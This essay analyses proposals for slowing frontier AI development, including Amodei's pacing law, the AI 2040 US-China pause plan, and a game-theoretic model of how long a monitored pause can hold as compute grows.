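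Amodei wants Congress to require such a wait. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. The last would let the authorities block the training or release of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). American AI legislation has largely stalled, but Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects this could change when Democrats take control of Congress in January.

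### New models kept coming

Google DeepMind released four models in seven weeks that autumn, the last of them on 18 November, according to the independent tester Artificial Analysis. One of the four, Gemini 4 Carbon, took first place on Artificial Analysis's index in late October, nine points above its predecessor. Anthropic released two new models on 9 November, eight weeks after Amodei's first essay.

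This makes it unlikely that the September promises had an immediate effect, but they could still have one later. Companies had probably done much of the work on these models before September. Counting releases can also mislead, because four small updates may add less capability than one large one. A better test would compare monthly gains on a fixed set of benchmarks before and after the promises, with the later period limited to models whose training began after the promises. As of early December, few such models exist, and Anthropic's postponed training run is the clearest sign that any company has changed its plans.

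### Too much and too little

Parekh recounts that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, dissented from Amodei's September proposal and that Washington called it a hoax. People who think pacing goes too far have two serious arguments. The first is that if AI speeds up medicine, delaying it will let people die who could have been saved. Amodei himself writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. The second is that China may catch up, since Amodei estimates that American labs are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead. He takes this risk seriously enough to call a complete pause "infeasible and undesirable", so he and these critics disagree about how much of its lead America can safely give up.

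Other critics think Amodei proposes far too little. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports several of the proposed laws but argues that Anthropic is itself racing to superintelligence, which encourages others to race. Amodei's defence is that a leading company can pull its rivals towards better safety practices. He says that rivals become more interested in a practice when recruits who turned them down tell them it attracted them to Anthropic. Mowshowitz accepts that this happens but considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate".

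To settle this, we would need to know how fast the other labs would go if Anthropic didn't exist, which nobody can observe. The claim made by critics who think pacing goes too far is easier to check. If they are right, a company or country that slows down alone should lose its place to a rival that doesn't.

### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends a strategy called Plan A, in which the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They pause in 2035, when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. Each country declares its compute, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and training takes place only in audited clusters.

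Existing diplomacy is a long way from an agreement to slow AI development. Amodei welcomes White House steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, but a hotline doesn't oblige anyone to slow down.

The economist Li Gan tested whether a pause of this kind could hold. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, starts with a leader and a follower six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and by copying the leader. If the leader halts, the follower has less and less left to copy, so it needs more than six months to catch up. In a simple version of the model,

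catch-up time / original lag = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u,

where u is the follower's progress from copying divided by its progress from its own research at the moment the leader halts. If copying contributes 3.9 times as much, the ratio is 2, and a six-month lag takes 12 months to close.

That is good news for a leader who wants to pause, but it depends on how much of the follower's progress comes from copying, which nobody has measured. Gan took both the six months and the 12 months from the AI Futures Project's judgments and worked out the share of copying that would make them consistent. In the full model, copying supplies 81% of the follower's progress at first, and if the real share is lower, the leader has less time.

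In this model, it can also backfire if the leader slows down alone. Gan tested a rule that makes the leader's researchers use an older AI model, much like Amodei's waiting period. The rule cuts the chance that the leader's own AI causes a catastrophe from 75% to 68%. But with the follower still racing, the chance that either country's AI causes one rises from 80% to 87%. The rule slows the leader mostly near the end, when AI is most dangerous, which lets a less careful follower catch up. A rule that limits the leader's research to 5% of its compute throughout, and gives 25% to safety, cuts the chance of a catastrophe from either country to 41%. These percentages depend on an assumed scenario, but they are a good reason to ask when a speed limit would slow a lab, as well as how much.

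### Why the agreement has a clock

Now suppose that both countries pause. Gan gives each a payoff of 2.5 if both keep the agreement and 1.0 if both race. A country that advances secretly gets 3.2 if its rival doesn't respond in time, and the rival gets 0.6. If inspectors catch the cheat in time, the rival restarts its own programme and both get 1.0. With p for the chance of being caught in time, cheating doesn't pay if

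1.0 × p + 3.2 × (1 − p) ≤ 2.5,

which requires p to be at least 32%. Inspectors can therefore deter cheating without being certain to catch it.

Inspectors have to catch a secret programme before the follower overtakes the paused leader, and they have less time to do so the later the programme starts. Gan assumes that compute keeps doubling every six months during the pause. Even if both countries keep to the agreement until then and the gap in capability stays the same, a programme that starts later will have more chips and close the gap sooner. Inspectors then have to search more intensively to have the same chance of catching it, which costs more. Each country gains only 1.5 from cooperating, so neither will spend more than that on inspections.

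| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Value of the agreement after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.70 |

Without an agreement, each country's payoff is 1.0, so by month 24 both would rather race than pay for monitoring. Cooperation stops being worthwhile at month 18.9, when the catch-up time falls below 6.9 months. If the agreement also commits the follower to as much safety research as the leader does, cooperation becomes more valuable and lasts until month 25.5. If monitoring costs half as much, it lasts until month 31.8. By then, so little of Gan's 36-month pause remains that both sides would restart before a cheater could catch up. If monitoring costs twice as much, no agreement is possible.

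Plan A's pause lasts 60 months, but extending Gan's equations puts the limit at about month 37, even with monitoring at half the cost. Gan's dates don't apply exactly to Plan A, because Gan's example pauses AI when it can automate coding, while Plan A pauses it at a higher level of capability.

The dates are also sensitive to the payoffs, and Gan says that no evidence guides some of the values behind them. With the much higher risks of the AI Futures Project's scenario, the leader would at first be too afraid of a race to restart when it caught the follower cheating, so its threat to restart wouldn't deter cheating. In that case, cooperation is possible only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. The model also treats being overtaken during the pause as a decisive loss, although in Gan's main example a leader that restarts on schedule still finishes first. The finding that the time to respond shrinks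 as long as compute grows depends least on these numbers.

### Stopping the clock

Gan's clock runs because nothing that the two countries do in the model affects the supply of chips. Compute is exogenous here, as it is in most takeoff models. An agreement could limit chip production too. Keeping Gan's other fitted values and changing only the growth of compute gives approximately these results:

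| Compute during the pause | Catch-up time at the start | Catch-up time after 24 months | Agreement can last until |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 6 months (Gan's assumption) | 12 months | 5.7 months | month 18.9 |
| Doubles every 12 months | 13.3 months | 9.4 months | about month 42 |
| Doesn't grow | about 15 months | about 15 months | no limit from compute |

Halving the growth of compute more than doubles how long the agreement lasts, but that is still less than Plan A's five years. Stopping the growth removes this limit.

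In the online discussion of *AI 2040*, a member of the Lightcone team that worked on the scenario proposed restricting the supply of compute, which he preferred to building many more data centres and suppressing better algorithms. His informed guess, which did not come from a model, was that this restriction alone could often gain 15 to 30 years.

A limit on production would have to cover every factory that makes advanced chips, including China's own. Inspections would be easier because the industry depends on a few suppliers, so inspectors could count chips as they left a small number of plants. They would also need a register of the chips that companies already own. Governments would have to compensate or overrule both chipmakers and companies that have borrowed money expecting AI to keep growing. Ordinary users would also get less computing power.

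Better software could undo the limit. If methods became three times as efficient every year, a fixed stock of chips would achieve the same gains as doubling compute every seven and a half months, close to Gan's original clock. The two countries would therefore have to slow research on methods as well as the supply of chips. One commenter on Plan A wanted to restrict what researchers may publish or tell one another. Kokotajlo replied that this would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, but he was open to it if governments had the will and could reduce that harm.

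The weaker country also has to accept the terms, and a freeze on chips would preserve the stronger country's advantage. In Gan's main example, each country expects an equal share of control if the agreement fails and they race. If the leader instead expects 55%, the follower gains less from cooperating and the agreement lasts only until month 10.8. China might reasonably demand more chips before it signed. But a follower with as much compute as the leader could close a six-month gap in 4.4 months. That is too fast for any agreement at Gan's original monitoring cost, though one could at least begin at half that cost.
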